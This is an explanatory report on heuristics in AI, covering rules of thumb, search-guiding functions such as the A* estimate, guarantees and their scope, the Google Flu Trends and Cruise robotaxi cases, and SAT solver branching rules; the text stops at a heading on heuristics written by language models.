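# Heuristic methods in AI: rules of thumb, search guidance, ad hoc design and use outside guaranteed scope

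## What "heuristic" means in AI, and what a guarantee is

In artificial intelligence (AI), a heuristic is, broadly, a method that people use because it tends to help, without proof that it always will. Examples include a physician's rule of thumb inside a diagnostic program and the estimate of remaining distance that helps a route planner choose which road to explore first. Engineers also use the word for parts of a program that they added simply because the program worked better afterwards, and for methods that have a proof but run under conditions the proof does not cover. These four kinds of heuristic fail in different ways, so anyone who relies on a system has reason to ask which of them it contains.

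### From Pólya to the first AI programs

"Heuristic" comes from the Greek *heuriskein*, "to find". The mathematician George Pólya made the word popular with *How to Solve It* (1945), a book on solving mathematical problems. Chow (2011) notes in *Heuristics, Concepts, and Cognitive Architecture* that Pólya used "heuristic" in the singular, as the name of a field, the study of how people discover and invent. Pólya's own advice included drawing a diagram, working backwards from an assumed solution, and looking for a related problem that has already been solved. These methods aren't certain to work, but they don't need to be, because the final product of such reasoning is sound mathematics, as Paritosh points out in *The Heuristic Reasoning Manifesto*. The student can guess freely because trying to prove the result afterwards exposes the bad guesses.

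AI researchers kept the guessing but often dropped the proof. Allen Newell, who had attended Pólya's courses at Stanford, worked with Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon on the Logic Theorist, a program of the mid-1950s that proved theorems in elementary logic. *Empirical Explorations of the Logic Theory Machine* (1957) defines a heuristic for a problem as a process that may solve it but offers no guarantee of doing so. The paper contrasts heuristics with the British Museum algorithm, its name for a procedure that generates every possible proof in turn. This procedure must eventually reach a proof of any provable theorem, but for most theorems it would take far too long.

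In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, written in 1960, the AI pioneer Minsky noted that if a program can recognise a solution, blind search through all the possibilities will find one wherever one exists. In one sense this makes every such problem trivial, but a full search of checkers involves some 10^40 move choices, and of chess some 10^120. Minsky reckoned that even a computer built from all the particles in the galaxy would take impossibly long to search chess. He therefore used "heuristic" for anything that improves problem-solving performance. Occasional failures were acceptable if the overall improvement was large enough. He warned against treating "heuristic" as the opposite of "foolproof", since some heuristic methods are foolproof and some methods that can fail are not heuristic.

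The warning had limited effect. In their anthology *Computers and Thought* (1963), Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman described a heuristic as a rule of thumb, trick, simplification or other device that drastically limits search, and said that it guarantees neither the best solution nor any solution at all. Four years later, Simon, Newell, Minsky and Feigenbaum wrote something closer to Minsky's view. Chow quotes them as denying that the word implies "any necessity of failure on some problems". They observed that many heuristics only change the order in which a program examines possibilities, or rule out possibilities that cannot be solutions. Within a decade, the field's founders had used the word in two senses that are both still current. One sense includes the lack of a guarantee, while the other requires only that a heuristic be helpful.

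### Why one definition does not cover the uses

Marc Romanycia and Francis Jeffry Pelletier's *What Is a Heuristic?* (1985) reviews the definitions that AI researchers had offered by then and identifies four features in them: an uncertain outcome, a basis in incomplete knowledge, an improvement in performance, and guidance in making decisions. A definition based on one of these features tends to exclude cases that fit another.

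Chow objects more strongly to the most common definition, that heuristics are procedures that do not guarantee a correct outcome. This definition works well for tic-tac-toe, where a procedure that never loses exists, and tolerably for chess, where one exists in principle. For most problems that people face, no such procedure exists even in principle, because nobody can state exactly what a correct outcome would be. Climate policy and decisions about job offers are examples. Every method for such problems then counts as a heuristic, so the word no longer separates heuristics from other methods. Chow compares this to defining terminal velocity as a velocity below that of light, which is true of every falling object and therefore useless as a definition.

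The accepted examples also differ greatly from one another. "Try to restate the problem in different terms" leaves open which terms to use and whether any will help. The "recognition heuristic" from psychology is a rule for choosing between alternatives by looking through them and taking the first one you recognise. Its steps are definite, and it always yields a choice if you recognise anything, though not necessarily a correct one. Chow responds by setting aside the heuristics of computer science and defining only those of human thought, which is reasonable for a thesis in the philosophy of mind but leaves the AI uses undefined. In *Heuristics*, the philosopher Williamson (2023) declines to give a precise definition because an early one might divide the subject in the wrong place.

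### Four senses

In AI, separating the senses of "heuristic" is more useful than looking for what they share. The division here sorts uses that occur across the literature, though no single author draws it in quite this form. Each sense concerns a different aspect of a method.

A *rule of thumb* is a rule that people justify by its having usually worked in the past. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1982) used "heuristic" in this sense for the informal judgmental rules inside expert systems, which are programs that apply knowledge collected from human specialists. Williamson starts from the same sense. His example is sniffing food to check whether it is still good to eat, which is quick and easy but misses food that has gone bad without smelling bad.

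A *search-guiding function* estimates how promising each option is, so that the search can try the most promising ones first. In this sense, "heuristic" describes a component's role, whatever its justification. In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) argued that a program that has limited processing resources and generates possible solutions one after another shows intelligence to the extent that it orders them so that real solutions are likely to come up early. Judea Pearl's textbook *Heuristics* (1984) uses the word in much the same way, for criteria that pick out the most promising of several courses of action.

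An *ad hoc component* is a part of a system whose form the designer chose because it fixed a problem at hand, without deriving it from a statement of the task. Minsky's phrase "any method or trick" allows such components, and so does the 1967 definition by Simon and his colleagues, which covers any addition, rearrangement or other modification that improves a program's power to find solutions in reasonable time. Neither definition requires ad hoc design, so the literature supports this sense of "heuristic" less directly than the other three.

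*Out-of-scope use* is the use of a method that has a guarantee under conditions where the assumptions of that guarantee fail or have not been checked. Lenat notes that a powerful theorem or technique proved for one domain may be a useful heuristic outside it. In his example, people guessed the values of some infinite series by pretending that the series were differentiable, and having a value made it much easier to prove. *Heuristic is as heuristic does!* (2020), a University of Edinburgh blog post, describes a looser, related sense from past encounters with the word in mathematical theories, where it seemed to mean that the writers were only hoping their work was rigorous.

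Since the questions are different, a method can be heuristic in one sense and not in another, as four kinds of system illustrate. A* (pronounced "A star") is a search method that finds a shortest path by adding the distance so far to an estimate of the distance remaining and exploring the path with the lowest total first. A medical expert system applies physicians' rules to a patient's findings. A neural network is a large numerical function whose settings a training procedure adjusts to fit examples. An approximation algorithm has a proved limit on how far its answer can fall short of the best one.

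| Method | Rule of thumb? | Guides a search? | Ad hoc? | Out-of-scope use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* search | Not necessarily; the estimate can come from a simplified version of the problem | Yes | No | Only if the estimate can exceed the true remaining cost |
| Medical expert system | Yes | Often; the rules steer it towards likely diagnoses | Often, in the way it combines its rules | No, if it has no theorem to begin with |
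| Neural network | Not as a whole, though designers follow many rules of thumb in training it | Only where it scores options for a search | Partly | Often, where theorems about its training assume conditions that do not hold |
| Approximation algorithm | No | Not usually | No | Only on inputs that break its assumptions |

The A* row causes the most confusion. Textbooks call its estimate a heuristic, yet A* provably returns a lowest-cost path if the estimate is *admissible*, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost. The expert system, by contrast, draws on plenty of experience, but no theorem guarantees its results.

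### The parts of a guarantee

In this report, a guarantee is a proved statement that a method has a particular property, either on every input or with a stated probability, provided certain assumptions hold. The *scope* of the guarantee is the inputs and conditions under which those assumptions hold.

A standard approximation algorithm illustrates all three parts. A traveller wants to visit a set of towns and return home as cheaply as possible. The algorithm first builds the cheapest network of links that connects all the towns with no loops. It then traces a walk around that network, using each link twice, and turns the walk into a tour by skipping towns already visited. The result costs at most twice as much as the best possible tour, for the following reasons.

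1. Remove one link from the best tour, and what remains still connects every town without a loop. So the cheapest connecting network costs no more than the best tour.
2. The walk uses every link of the network twice, so it costs at most twice the best tour.
3. Skipping a town replaces a detour by a direct link. If a direct link never costs more than a detour, skipping adds nothing.

The guaranteed property is "at most twice the best cost", and the inputs are all finite sets of towns with a price for each pair. Step 3 assumes that going directly between two towns never costs more than going through a third. Road distances satisfy this assumption, but air fares often don't, since a direct flight can cost more than two flights through a hub.

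Suppose that flights from town A to B, C and D cost 1 each, B to D and C to D cost 2 each, and B to C costs 100. The cheapest network consists of the three flights from A. If the algorithm takes the towns in alphabetical order, it returns the tour A, B, C, D, A, which costs 1 + 100 + 2 + 1 = 104. The tour A, B, D, C, A costs 6. The theorem is still true, but its factor-of-two guarantee does not cover these prices. The program ran as written and returned a valid tour, and nothing in the output indicates that the guarantee no longer applies.

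In a footnote, Chow makes the same point about simpler procedures. The rules of division guarantee a right answer only for numbers of the right kind, and the rules of probability guarantee one only if the initial probabilities are right.

### Soundness, completeness, optimality and probability

Guarantees also cover different properties, which are easily confused. A method is *sound* if every answer it returns is correct, *complete* if it finds a solution whenever one exists, and *optimal* if no solution is better than the one it returns. A program that always replies "I don't know" is sound, because it never returns an answer, but it is useless. The touring algorithm is sound and complete for finding a round trip, but it is not optimal. It guarantees only that the trip is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

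*Probabilistic bounds* guarantee the property with a stated probability, and what they cover depends on where the randomness comes from. The Miller–Rabin test, a standard check for whether a large number is prime, makes random choices. If an odd number is not prime, one round of the test fails to detect this with probability at most 1/4, so twenty independent rounds all fail with probability below one in a trillion. This bound holds even if an adversary picks the number, because the randomness comes from the test. Bounds for systems that learn from examples usually rely on the randomness in how the examples are drawn, and they assume that later cases come from the same source. The program cannot check that assumption by making more random choices.

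Failures of soundness and of completeness also look different to the person using the program. Paritosh describes two ways in which programs that answer questions from stored knowledge fail. Sometimes the program finds no answer, because it has gaps in its knowledge or too few computing resources, and sometimes it gives an unreasonable one. A program that mined text for answers put an expectant mother's daily need for folic acid at 360 tons, and a question about the earth's diameter produced an answer of 14 feet. Users can see when an answer is missing, but they notice a wrong answer only if they know enough to doubt it. Almost any reader would reject these two, but many would have accepted a diameter of 5,000 miles (the true figure is about 7,900). A wrong output that carries no sign of being wrong is a *silent failure*.

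### "Algorithm or heuristic?"

An algorithm is ordinarily defined as a set of instructions that determines at each moment what to do next. Every heuristic that runs on a computer is an algorithm by this definition, although textbooks often present heuristics and algorithms as opposites. Heuristic programs are precise enough to serve as scientific theories. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) offered theirs as a theory of human problem solving because it predicts which problems in a series a person with that program would solve and how difficult each would be.

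The contrast between heuristics and algorithms makes sense only if "algorithm" means "procedure with a guarantee", and one must then specify what the procedure is guaranteed to do. Bach (2025), writing as a software tester, argues in *Heuristic Value is a Relationship* that something is a heuristic only in relation to a problem and the person solving it. Long division is guaranteed to divide one number by another, but it is a heuristic for splitting a restaurant bill because the diners may not agree that equal shares are fair.

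A reader of Bach's raised a harder case. A program looks for numbers in a set that add up to a given total by trying random selections until one fits or it reaches a limit on attempts. Asked whether this is an algorithm or a heuristic, Bach answered that it sounds like both. More precisely, in the terms above, the method is sound, because the program can add up any selection before reporting it, and incomplete, because it may give up although a solution exists. Bach also remarks that a procedure certain to succeed in unlimited time is a heuristic for someone who has only limited time. By that standard, the British Museum algorithm is also a heuristic.

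This seems right but needs refining for A*, where people call the estimate a heuristic even when the search as a whole has a proof. The proof concerns the cost of the path. No theorem guarantees that the estimate will save much time on a particular map, which is its purpose. So the estimate is heuristic with respect to speed, not correctness. A heuristic is usually a well-defined algorithm with no guarantee that it has the property someone wants on the problem at hand.

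### Three questions for each sense

A method can be good without a guarantee. Williamson equates reliability with the probability that a method gives a correct solution, and that probability can be high even when nobody has proved anything about it. It can also be low or unknown, and a user can't tell which from the word "heuristic" alone.

The consequences of an error depend on how the heuristic is used. A poor estimate wastes some computing time in a search that will examine the other options anyway, but a bad rule in a diagnostic program can put a patient on the wrong drug.

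Whether anyone notices a heuristic's error depends partly on the output, as with the folic acid, and partly on the user. Williamson observes that people who rely on a heuristic without recognising it as one, and who know of no better method, may take its results as beyond dispute. People who do this will not look for a mistake.

A heuristic's measured success rate describes only the cases on which it was tested. Sniffing is a better test for some foods than for others, so a cook who has used it successfully on milk learns little about how well it works on rice. Lenat also warns that a valid and useful heuristic can become invalid as conditions change. Even if the touring algorithm passed ten thousand tests on road maps, with every tour at most twice as long as the shortest, its owner would not know how it performs on air fares.

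## Rules of thumb: when they work and when they fail

People use a rule of thumb because it has worked before, so they assume that the next case will resemble the earlier ones. Lenat tried to work out when this assumption is likely to hold by building programs that used such rules and seeing where the rules stopped helping.

### The if-part of a rule

Lenat describes heuristics as "compiled hindsight", meaning rules that would have led people to their present knowledge sooner if they had known them. Hindsight can justify almost any advice, though. Pólya's maxims explain well how someone could have found a proof but give little help to a student with a new problem. Lenat therefore required a rule to have an if-part that states when it applies and a then-part that states what to do.

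Lenat's example comes from mathematics, where composing two operations means feeding the output of one into the other. The advice "Compose two operations and study the result" has no if-part to limit when it applies. A program with a hundred operations could apply it to 10,000 ordered pairs, and each result would be another operation to compose. Lenat calls this kind of maxim an explosive rather than a heuristic. His usable version applies only when both operations have already proved valuable, the outputs of the first largely overlap with the inputs of the second, and the two are also connected in some other way.

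Lenat tested the idea with AM, a program that began with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 rules for proposing and judging new ones. Of the first 200 concepts that AM defined, he counted 125 (62.5%) as acceptable, meaning that mathematicians already had a name for the concept and AM found something nontrivial about it. He counted only 29 of the next 300 as acceptable. By then AM had moved from sets to numbers, but its rules were still about sets, and it was defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

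Lenat then added one rule, which favoured conjectures linking a concept to the operations used to define it (primes and multiplication rather than primes and addition). With this rule AM found 27 acceptable concepts and 220 poor ones, compared with 29 and 271 before, and the success rate rose from 9% to 11%. AM's old rules were unchanged, but they did not suit the subject it was now applying them to. Lenat concluded that AM would need a few tens of new rules to keep up its original success rate.

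### Continuity, stability and observability

To explain results like these, Lenat imagines a function that measures how appropriate each action is in each situation. Rules of thumb work where this function changes slowly, so that similar situations call for similar actions and what was right last year is still right today. He admits that nobody can compute such a function and that the real world is less orderly. He claims only that people often do well by acting as if the function existed and changed slowly. He names three conditions for this, and a rule fails in a different way depending on which one is missing.

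*Continuity* means that similar situations call for similar actions. Without it, two cases can look alike but need opposite actions. "If an object is falling, catch it" is good advice for most objects, but people burn themselves every year by catching hot irons. Drawing a diagram is an excellent way to guess whether a conjecture in plane geometry is true, but it often misleads in real analysis, the rigorous study of functions and limits. People tend to draw functions as smooth curves, so a diagram can seem to confirm a conjecture that is false for functions that are not smooth.

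*Stability* means the world changes slowly compared with the time it takes to learn a rule and use it. Lenat's example of an unstable domain is share prices. By the time traders have seen enough cases to trust a pattern, the pattern may have disappeared, leaving the rule useless or harmful.

*Observability* means that people can gather data about the domain. Without data, they can't form good rules or find out that a rule is bad. A bank that refuses every applicant from a certain district, for instance, never learns how many of them would have repaid, so it doesn't see the rule's mistakes and keeps using it. Lenat thought this the tightest of the three constraints in 1982, because few fields allowed a program to collect its own data. His condition concerns how people learn and evaluate rules, but applying a rule also requires data, since whoever applies it has to be able to tell whether the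 if-part is true at that moment.

Lenat also sketched how a rule's usefulness varies with the task. For "ask a human expert", he plotted usefulness against the difficulty of the problem. On trivial problems the rule wastes time, because the program could look up the answer faster. It helps on moderately hard problems. On very hard ones the expert won't know the answer either, whereas a simulation might have worked. If the problem is impossible, asking is no worse than anything else.

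He thought most rules have a curve of this general shape. It is positive over some range, often negative just outside it, and zero far away, where the rule never comes into play. A rule about catching falling objects, for example, has no effect on someone filling in a tax return. If he is right, the dangerous cases lie close to the good ones, where the if-part still seems to match but the action is no longer appropriate.

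### Why a simple rule can beat a fitted model

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study "fast-and-frugal" heuristics, which are simple rules that use little information. They argue that such rules sometimes predict better than elaborate statistical models, so a rule of thumb can be worth using even when a more complex method is available.

In *Risk, uncertainty, and heuristics*, Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2014) distinguish risk from uncertainty. Under risk, as in roulette, people know the possible outcomes and know or can measure their probabilities, so they can calculate the best action. Under uncertainty, people can't reliably estimate the probabilities, or don't even know all the options and outcomes. Mousavi and Gigerenzer argue that a simple rule can do well under uncertainty because it is simple, provided that it matches the structure of its environment.

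The recognition heuristic is one example. When researchers asked students whether Detroit or Milwaukee was larger, 90% of German students answered correctly, compared with 60% of American students. Most of the Germans had never heard of Milwaukee, so they picked the city they recognised. The Americans recognised both and couldn't use the rule. The rule works here because people hear more about large cities. It would not help in deciding which of two cities has cleaner air.

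A standard result in statistics explains how ignoring information can help. Suppose that the quantity to predict is a true value plus random noise. A method that learns from a sample of past data will make a somewhat different prediction for each sample it might have received. The gap between its average prediction and the true value is the method's *bias*. The *variance* measures how far its predictions scatter around their own average from one sample to another. The error in any one case is then the sum of three parts: the noise, the scatter and the bias. When we square this sum and average over samples and noise, the cross-products cancel, as long as the noise in the new case is independent of the sample. What remains is

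expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

where "noise" now stands for the average squared size of the random part. No method can do anything about that term. A rule fixed in advance has no variance, because it gives the same answer whatever the sample. A fitted model adjusts itself to the data, which usually lowers its bias, but it also adjusts itself to accidents of the particular sample (this is called overfitting), and that raises its variance.

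Suppose a fixed rule has a squared bias of 4, and a fitted model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 60/*n*, where *n* is the number of past observations. Without the noise, which is the same for both, their errors are as follows.

| Observations (*n*) | Fixed rule | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| 60 | 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 600 | 4 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |

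The fixed rule predicts more accurately with fewer than 20 observations, and the fitted model does so with more, even though the fitted model has the smaller bias throughout. The observations must also come from the same conditions as the case to be predicted. If those conditions change abruptly every 15 observations, the fitted model never has 20 relevant observations, however many years of records are available. Lenat's stability condition can therefore favour a crude rule over a sophisticated one. But a change in the world can also make the fixed rule less accurate, by raising its squared bias from 4 to 25.

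### Last week's flu against Google's model

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the proportion of visits to American doctors that were flu-related. Google's engineers picked 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted a model to data from 2003 to 2007. Its estimates for the following year had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but it then missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google enlarged the model to about 160 variables, and between August 2011 and September 2013 the new version overestimated the proportion in 100 of 108 weeks. Google closed the service in 2015.

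In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Google's estimates with a rule that has no parameters to fit and predicts that this week's proportion will equal last week's official figure. They used every week for which Google had published an estimate, from March 2007 to August 2015. The rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google's model by 0.38. The rule also had the smaller error in most weeks in each of the ten US surveillance regions.

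They suggest several reasons. Google's model had learned from years in which flu peaked in winter, so it underestimated a summer outbreak. People also search for flu because they have read about it in the news, not only because they are ill. The rule adapts quickly because it uses no older data. *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) cites a calculation by Castle, one of the commentators, that shows this last point for a simple kind of series. If the series' average jumps and the forecaster doesn't notice, the rule has no expected bias in the next period, while the theoretically best model for the old conditions does. Suppose a weekly figure has stayed around 2% and jumps to 5%. Both methods miss the jump. A week later the rule predicts about 5%, while the old model still pulls its forecast back towards 2%.

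This is good evidence against Google's model but weaker evidence for simple rules in general, because the rule started from the previous week's official figure and Google's model was built on searches. A fairer comparison is with a two-parameter regression on the same official figure, which gave nearly identical results to the rule. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also reran the comparison using the CDC's initial reports instead of the corrected final ones. The regression's average error was then 0.24 points, against 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google's model, although the rule still beat the regression on a measure based on medians.

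They also tested an equally simple rule, which predicts the figure from the same time last year. Its average error was 0.73 points, almost twice that of Google's model, so simplicity alone was not enough. The rule that worked suited a quantity that changes gradually from week to week but follows a different course each year.

Other comparisons also give mixed results. The same paper reports a study of a rule that predicts customers will buy again only if they have bought something in the last nine months, a cut-off managers already used. The rule misclassified 23% of an airline's customers, while a statistical model fitted to their purchases misclassified 27%. For a clothing firm, the figures were 17% for the rule and 25% for the model. The two methods tied at an online CD retailer.

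### The case against simple rules

The best-known criticism of rules of thumb comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they accept that people's heuristics are usually effective, and their main objection is that the errors heuristics do produce are systematic and predictable. Mousavi and Gigerenzer discuss a different view, that a heuristic saves effort but reduces accuracy. They attribute it to Kahneman and a later co-author, Shane Frederick, and call it a misunderstanding.

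In one experiment, people read short descriptions of individuals and estimated the chance that each was an engineer. The experimenters told some participants that the descriptions came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. For any description, the odds in favour of "engineer" should be about 5.4 times higher in the first case, since (70/30) ÷ (30/70) ≈ 5.4, but participants gave nearly the same answers in both. They apparently judged by how well the description fitted their picture of an engineer and ignored the proportions.

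The bias–variance calculation shows when each side is right. The participants in this experiment didn't have to estimate the proportions from a small sample, because the researchers had told them. Using the proportions would have removed a bias without adding variance, so the simple rule had no advantage. The same is true wherever someone has plenty of relevant data from a stable source. Between 20 and 600 observations, the fitted model in the table above improves from 4 to 1.1, while the fixed rule doesn't improve. Gigerenzer's side is right where data are scarce or go out of date quickly, and where the rule suits the environment. How often real decisions are like this is an empirical question that a laboratory puzzle and a series of flu figures can't settle in general.

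Systematic errors can also be missed by looking only at average error, since a rule that does very well on average can still fail every time a particular rare situation comes up. If a hundred forecasters all follow that rule, they will all be wrong in that situation, whereas their mistakes would partly cancel if each had fit a model to their own sample.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. It also hit her, stopped, and then moved off with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to investigate the cause, and released a redacted copy of the findings in a filing with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

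The car moved off because Cruise's software followed a rule for deciding whether to pull over out of traffic after a collision or stay where it was. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on who else was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, because a car standing in a traffic lane blocks the road and other drivers may run into it. Cruise's engineers had also foreseen that pulling over would sometimes be wrong. The software would have made an emergency stop if it had registered a frontal impact with the pedestrian.

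But the software registered a side impact. It located collisions using its record of where nearby objects had been just beforehand. At that moment the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect little of the pedestrian except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The rule for a side impact was to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and should have stayed where it was, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place. The car would have stayed still if the software had correctly identified either the point of impact or the lane.

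After that, no one had time to intervene. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, started again about a twentieth of a second later, and reached 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's movement, so one rear wheel turned out of step with the others. This triggered a separate fault response, which stopped the car at 8.8 seconds. Without that response, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the car might have continued for as much as 100 feet.

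Exponent's report for Cruise found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software applied its rule to a wrong description of the crash. In Lenat's terms, the case lacked continuity, because a person beside the car and a person in front of its wheels can produce similar sensor readings but require opposite actions. It also lacked observability at the moment of use. Exponent adds that an alert human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

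Koopman thinks the software had enough information to do the same. It had been tracking a pedestrian who was probably hit and then disappeared from its records. He argues that the car should not have moved again without at least a remote operator's permission. He also criticises the industry's term for the goal of the pull-over, a "minimal risk condition". The term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal.

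To put his argument as a calculation, let *p* be the probability that someone is under the car. Suppose, for illustration, that staying put when the road is clear does 1 unit of harm, through delay and the risk of a second collision, and that moving with a person underneath does 1,000. The expected harm is then 1,000*p* from moving and 1 − *p* from staying, so staying is better whenever *p* exceeds 1/1,001. A rule that acts on the most likely description of the crash, here a side impact, would still move the car at a *p* of 0.4, far above that threshold.

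Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems and changed the collision software. It said that with the new software, the car would have stayed still in this case. Cruise filed the recall on 7 November 2023, according to NHTSA, the American road safety agency.

### Reliability, safety and predicting failures

A rule of thumb can be highly reliable, and when data is scarce it may be more reliable than anything fitted to that data. But its success rate holds only for the kind of case it was tested on, and the cases it is used on can change quickly, as they did for AM within a single run.

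How dangerous a rule is depends mainly on its then-part. Relying on last week's flu figure is harmless if it is wrong by a fifth of a percentage point. A rule that moves a car needs a much more certain if-part, or a cautious action to fall back on when the situation is unclear. Copying a rule across many machines also makes it more dangerous. All 950 of Cruise's systems had the same flaw and would have made the same mistake in the same circumstances.

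An engineer can often predict how a rule will fail by going through its if-part and asking which situations would look the same to the system but need a different action. Predicting how often it will fail is harder. Cruise estimated afterwards that its software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. Even at the higher of these rates, they had about a 60% chance of covering five million miles without such a collision, so a clean record up to that October would have provided very little evidence about the rule.

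## Functions that guide a search

A search-guiding function determines only what a program examines next, unlike Cruise's pull-over rule, which determined what the car did. Depending on the search procedure, the function's errors may just waste time or may make the final answer wrong. A* is a good first example because researchers have worked out exactly what conditions its estimate must meet.

### How A* works

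A* looks for the cheapest path from a start to a goal on a map of points joined by links, where each link has a cost. *Heuristic Search*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines a heuristic function *h* as one that takes a point *n* and returns a number, zero or more, that estimates the cost of the cheapest path from *n* to a goal. A* adds this to *g*(*n*), the cost of the path it has actually followed from the start to *n*:

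*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

So *f*(*n*) estimates the cost of a whole trip through *n*. The program keeps a list of unfinished paths and works as follows.

1. Put the start on the list, as a path with no links.
2. Take off the list the path whose last point has the lowest *f*.
3. If that path ends at the goal, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise, extend it along each link from its last point, put the new paths on the list, and go back to step 2.

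The program stops only when it takes a path to the goal off the list. When it first adds such a path, a better one may still be unexplored.

According to Wikipedia's article "A* search algorithm", the method came out of Shakey, a project to build a mobile robot that could plan its own actions. Nils Nilsson proposed a search guided by *h* alone, Bertram Raphael suggested adding *g*, and Peter Hart came up with the condition now called admissibility. In *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) complained that the field had various ad hoc search strategies but no underlying theory.

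A map with four points shows why the condition matters. The link from the start S to A has length 1, and the link from S to B has length 2. A and B each have a link of length 3 to the goal G. The path through A therefore has length 4, and the path through B has length 5. We set *h*(B) = 3, which is exactly right, and compare two values for *h*(A).

| | *h*(A) = 5 | *h*(A) = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| *f*(A) | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
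| *f*(B) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Program extends first | B | A |
| Path to G now on the list | S, B, G with *f* = 5 | S, A, G with *f* = 4 |
| Lowest *f* elsewhere on the list | 6 (A) | 5 (B) |
| Path returned | S, B, G, cost 5 | S, A, G, cost 4 |

When *h*(A) is 5, the program returns the worse path without following the link from A to G. The output gives no sign of the error, since the returned path exists and its cost is 5.

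### Why an admissible estimate is enough

An admissible *h* never overestimates the remaining cost, and this ensures that the program returns a cheapest path. To prove this, let *C* be the cost of a cheapest path. Until the program returns a path, its list always contains the beginning of a cheapest path. The start is one such beginning, and whenever the program takes one off the list, it puts the same beginning back with one more link.

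Suppose this beginning ends at *n*. Then *g*(*n*) is the cost of the first part of a lowest-cost path, and *h*(*n*) is at most the cost of the rest, so *f*(*n*) is at most *C*. Now suppose the list also contains a complete path to the goal that costs more than *C*. No cost remains at the goal, so *h* is zero there and this path's *f* equals its cost. That is higher than *f*(*n*), so the program will extend the path at *n* first. The same is true at every later step, so the program never returns the higher-cost path.

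The proof also depends on the program finishing. It will finish if a path exists, each point has finitely many links, and every link costs at least some fixed positive amount, because then only finitely many paths cost *C* or less. Practical versions save memory by keeping only one path to each point, and they have to replace it if they later find a lower-cost one.

The same argument gives a weaker guarantee under a weaker assumption. If *h*(*n*) never exceeds *w* times the true remaining cost, where *w* is at least 1, then *f*(*n*) and the cost of the path the program returns are both at most *w* × *C*. In the example, *h*(A) = 5 is 5/3 of the true value, so the returned path can cost at most 4 × 5/3, or about 6.7. The program returned a path costing 5.

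The bound is useful when an estimate goes slightly out of date. Suppose a route planner estimates the remaining time as the straight-line distance divided by the highest speed limit on the map, 110 km/h. This is admissible as long as no driver goes faster. If the government raises the motorway limit to 130 km/h and nobody updates the planner, the old estimate can be too high by a factor of 130/110, or about 1.18. The planner may then miss the fastest route, but the route it returns will take at most 18% longer. Engineers sometimes multiply an admissible estimate by a chosen factor *w* because this often makes the search much faster, and they know the resulting route will take at most *w* times as long as the fastest one.

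The usual way to get an admissible estimate is to solve a simpler version of the problem exactly. In the fifteen puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a frame with one empty square. If tiles could slide over one another, the number of moves each tile needed would be its distance in squares from its place, and the sum of these distances is the estimate. Every solution to the real puzzle also solves this easier one, so the estimate can't exceed the number of moves the real puzzle requires.

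### Errors that cost only time

An admissible estimate guarantees that A* finds a lowest-cost path if one exists, but not that it finds one quickly. For example, an estimate of zero everywhere is admissible, but it makes A* search outward from the start in all directions. An estimate can also be badly misleading at particular points. The textbook's example map includes a point that looks close to the goal but has no path to it, and A* may waste some effort there before it moves on.

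Branching rules in SAT solvers are a purer case. A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. Engineers use such solvers to check circuit designs, among other things. The solver picks a variable, tries a value, works out what follows, and backs up if it reaches a contradiction. The branching rule chooses the variable. Consider these four conditions:

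- *x* or *y*
- *x* or not *y*
- not *x* or *z*
- not *x* or not *z*

If the solver tries *x* first, it needs only two cases. If *x* is true, the last two conditions require *z* to be both true and false, and if *x* is false, the first two require the same of *y*. Suppose the problem also contains ten variables unrelated to the contradiction. A simple solver whose branching rule picked those ten first could repeat the same two cases 1,024 times before reaching the same answer, that no solution exists. Modern solvers avoid much of this repetition by recording the cause of each contradiction.

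Anyone can check the solver's answer. If it finds a solution, substituting the values shows whether they work. When they find no solution, many solvers write out a proof that none exists. Here the first two conditions together imply *x* and the last two imply not *x*, a contradiction. A separate checker can verify each step without knowing which variables the solver tried or why, so a bug in the branching rule can't make the checker accept a false answer.

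This assumes that the solver has time to finish. With a time limit, a poor branching rule can leave the user without an answer, but the user will know that the solver failed.

### Planning heuristics written by language models

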